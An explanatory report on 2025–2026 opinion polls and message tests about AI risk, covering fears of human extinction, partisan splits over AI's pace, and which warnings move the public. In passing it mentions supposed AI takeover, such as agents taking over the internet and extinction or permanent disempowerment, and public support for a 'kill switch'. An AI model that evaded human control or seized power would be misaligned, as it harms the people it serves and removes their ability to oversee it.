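Eighteen days after the leaders' call, Quinnipiac University published another poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% quoted in headlines. Another 11% were not concerned at all.

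Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose human misuse, 33% chose autonomous agents, and 12% had no opinion. Both options mentioned harm "to humanity", so the result doesn't show that Americans care more about immediate harms than about extinction. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a deadly virus would have chosen human misuse, as would someone worried about cloned voices and fraud.

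Few people trusted the executives who were giving the warnings. 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI, 78% of adults said more power for themselves, 78% said replacing human workers, and 71% said scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must have named both power and scientific and medical advances.

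Some people who distrust AI executives may dismiss their warnings as salesmanship, as many critics do, while others may reason that a product must be dangerous if even its sellers admit it. Quinnipiac's question measures trust in the leaders generally, so it can't show which reaction is more common.

In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. The 86% figure is more informative because the question mentioned a drawback. But the question didn't mention higher prices or losing ground to China, which opponents of a real bill would certainly bring up, and respondents didn't have to say who should write the standards.

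### The pace of AI and the two parties

About three-quarters of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

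The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September and found that somewhat fewer, 64%, thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The result may differ from Quinnipiac's because of the wording, since someone content with the present pace might still want companies to wait for a safety check.

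Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would benefit. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

Fortune's article also includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

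Democrats and Republicans had similar views on the speed of AI in the spring. On 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought it was moving too fast, with only a small gap between the parties. The gap was also small three weeks later, when YouGov (2026) asked a similar question. By late September the parties were much further apart in AP-NORC's survey and in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

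Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the two parties' figures had almost exactly switched, while the national figure had barely changed.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
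| YouGov | 9–11 May | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| Rutgers University | August | Confident in AI to act in the public interest | 44% | 56% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

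The party gap on AI's speed was nine points and then five in YouGov's polls, and 22 points in AP-NORC's. Nearly all of the difference between the pollsters comes from Republicans, who were less likely to say "too fast" in September. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could explain that. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a randomly selected one, so part of the difference may come from who answered. The Rutgers results suggest that the parties had begun to move apart before the leaders made their call.

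On other questions the parties still agreed. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. The same was true of protecting workers. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China, and Democrats cared more about limiting environmental damage.

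Differences by age are less consistent. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. In AP-NORC's survey, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. But in YouGov's poll at the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. The pollsters divided the ages differently, and people in their late thirties, whom YouGov included in its younger group, may have more use for AI at work than students.

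### Whether the leaders' warnings moved opinion

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, read a September Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed the AI leaders' warnings. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). "Terrified" is a strong word for people who see a moderate risk. The poll was also taken only after the warnings, so it can't show what people thought before them.

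Questions that pollsters asked both before and after September provide a better test. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said so in September. The share who expected more good was 34% both times. The two-point drop is well within sampling error, and a large rise in the share expecting harm is unlikely. But the question was about daily life, and someone Amodei had convinced that AI agents could take over the internet might still have expected AI to save her time at work.

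The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly doesn't appear to have jumped either. It was 63% of adults in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure. Leaving them out raises the February figure to 75%, and opinion then seems to have softened by September. YouGov's figure in early May was also higher, at 71%. The polls differ too much to establish a fall, but they don't suggest a surge.

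Over a longer period, fear of extinction has clearly grown among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The AI leaders addressed both groups, so their warnings can't be the whole explanation. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI because the president supported it, or conservatives may have resisted a cause they associated with regulation.

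Two telephone polls also suggest a rise since 2023. In January of that year, 55% of respondents told Monmouth University that they were at least somewhat worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, compared with 73% in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac asked about "concern" and about what AI "could potentially" do, and more people will probably agree to that than to being worried, but the wording would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole 18-point gap.

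Even a sudden jump in September would have had several possible causes. The Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's solution to a famous mathematical problem and Jacob Coxon's resignation had all been in the news since July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans the same questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July. A third round could show whether opinion changed after the summer, but not which event changed it. To isolate the leaders' effect, pollsters would have needed to question a new random sample each day in early September and look for a sudden change after the 12th.

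### Eighteen messages in competition

Some campaigners have tested messages directly. Marketing specialists at the Seismic Foundation wanted to know which warnings would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested the messages using maximum difference scaling, which prevents people from rating everything highly. Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. After 15 rounds, a typical person had seen every message three or four times.

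Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six. The oldest respondents reacted most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 reacted most strongly to messages about inequality.

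Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but their test shows only that it was less effective than other themes. Participants had to choose a worst message whenever they chose a best one, so some themes had to rank at the bottom however persuasive they were. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a warning of extinction made people more likely to act than no message would. A campaign that can run only one advertisement should probably choose jobs, but the test doesn't show that adding a second one about extinction would be a waste.

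Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme. Without it, the other two came out about neutral. With different writers, extinction might have scored higher, or jobs much lower.

The researchers offer three psychological explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. The jobs theme was more successful, but people in the focus groups, though they cared a great deal about work, often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a matter for politics.

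Two of the paper's four authors work for Seismic, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The paper lists no outside funder. All four want rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, so they had little reason to make extinction look like a weak message. But they do have a strategy to recommend. They hope public anger about jobs and about chatbots that harm children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability, which would also help prevent catastrophes.

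With this plan, Seismic hopes to use attention to current harms to win protection against extinction, which is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. The researchers concede that lawmakers might pass only narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

### Famous names and a real incident

Warnings from AI leaders did poorly in one test in the summer of 2026. The research company Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and summarised the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants in this kind of research turn a dial up or down while they listen, which shows researchers which sentences they like.

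On 28 and 29 July, Engagious tested a script that said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants no longer saw warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

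This fits Seismic's view that people respond to concrete examples. It is also reasonable, since an actual event is better evidence than the opinion of someone who sells the product. But the test can't separate the effect of dropping the names from the effect of adding the incident. A script with both the names and the incident might have worked better still, and one with neither might have worked as well as the first.

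Engagious also changed the script by replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe applied to them, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. The new script acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, after which participants began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. The second round consisted of different sessions held at least two weeks later, when participants might have seen other news. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid, and the summary contains no scores, so readers can't judge how large the "sizable" effect was. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country.

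In the first round, participants supported six specific measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. If the wider public responds the same way, campaigners don't need to convince everyone that AI might end humanity to win support for rules that would reduce that risk.

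Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy, as well as its claim that AI would make an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious describes the script as full of weak arguments, so its failure is weak evidence of how a well-made industry advertisement would do.

### A talk at Harvard

A longer argument about extinction did change some minds at Nate Soares's Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from a moderator for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13. Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same survey questions before and after, and could match the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

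The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from around 50% to around 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

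Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them. Experts may have known the arguments already, or the moderator's objections may have made more sense to them, but two people are too few to support either explanation.

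The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the researchers didn't contact attendees later to see whether the change lasted. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. Those who stayed had just spent an hour with Soares, who plainly hoped they would give a high number. Soares co-wrote the study and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this risk. Harvard's science division, its library and the Harvard Book Store hosted the event.

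The result still qualifies the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that a message as stark as the book's title may make people defensive, since an hour of argument moved several newcomers. But those newcomers had chosen to listen, and most voters will never attend a talk like this one. Sending a short message to a stranger on the internet is also a different test.

None of these studies varied the speaker alone. Engagious changed the evidence along with the names, Seismic and the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi compared topics, and the Harvard audience heard only one speaker. To measure the speaker's effect, researchers would have to show randomly assigned groups the same warning and attribute it to Amodei, a university scientist, a general or nobody, depending on the group. The samples would need to be large enough to compare liberals with conservatives, because the Engagious groups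 suggest that the same name can help with one audience and fail with the other.

### How other countries compare

People outside the United States also worry about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings in September 2026. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. More people worried about its effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%). 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Men and wealthier people were more optimistic. Respondents ranked AI low among important problems, as Americans did in Gallup's polls.

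Europeans may be more relaxed than Americans about AI at work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which over 60% viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, although 84% wanted careful management of them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans that year, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The researchers note that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe, which could make new technology less frightening. But one question was about machines in the workplace and the other about permanent unemployment, so the surveys don't show how much Europeans and Americans actually differ.

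*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found little difference between the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, the researchers asked 3,979 Americans, 3,701 Germans and 3,738 Italians the same questions. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one included both possibilities.

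The researchers then asked respondents whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how far each statement moved those figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
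|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The warning about jobs increased demand for government action but didn't make people more willing to act themselves. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build a movement around AI's threat to jobs, even though jobs were the strongest theme in Seismic's test. The experiment also casts doubt on tests that rely on what people say they would do, because nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition but only about 3% then did so on the website.

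A politician's optimistic or pessimistic statement about AI mainly affected readers who had started out with the opposite view, so it did not push people further towards the extremes. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why parties had given AI so little attention, since it would not have helped a party looking for an issue that divides voters. That was in 2024, before the fights over data centres and before Republicans and Democrats moved apart on the speed of AI development.

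The experiment was about jobs and the economy, so it can't show whether warnings of extinction mobilise people. The respondents came from online panels that matched each country's population by age, sex and region but leaned slightly young and left-wing. The Italian province of Bolzano paid for the work, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays Battiston's salary. Neither funder sells AI or campaigns against it, as far as the paper's declarations show.

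About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again. Those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have drawn people's attention away from AI. But the effects in the message tests of 2025 and 2026 might fade too, since Seismic, Engagious and the Harvard researchers all measured immediate reactions.
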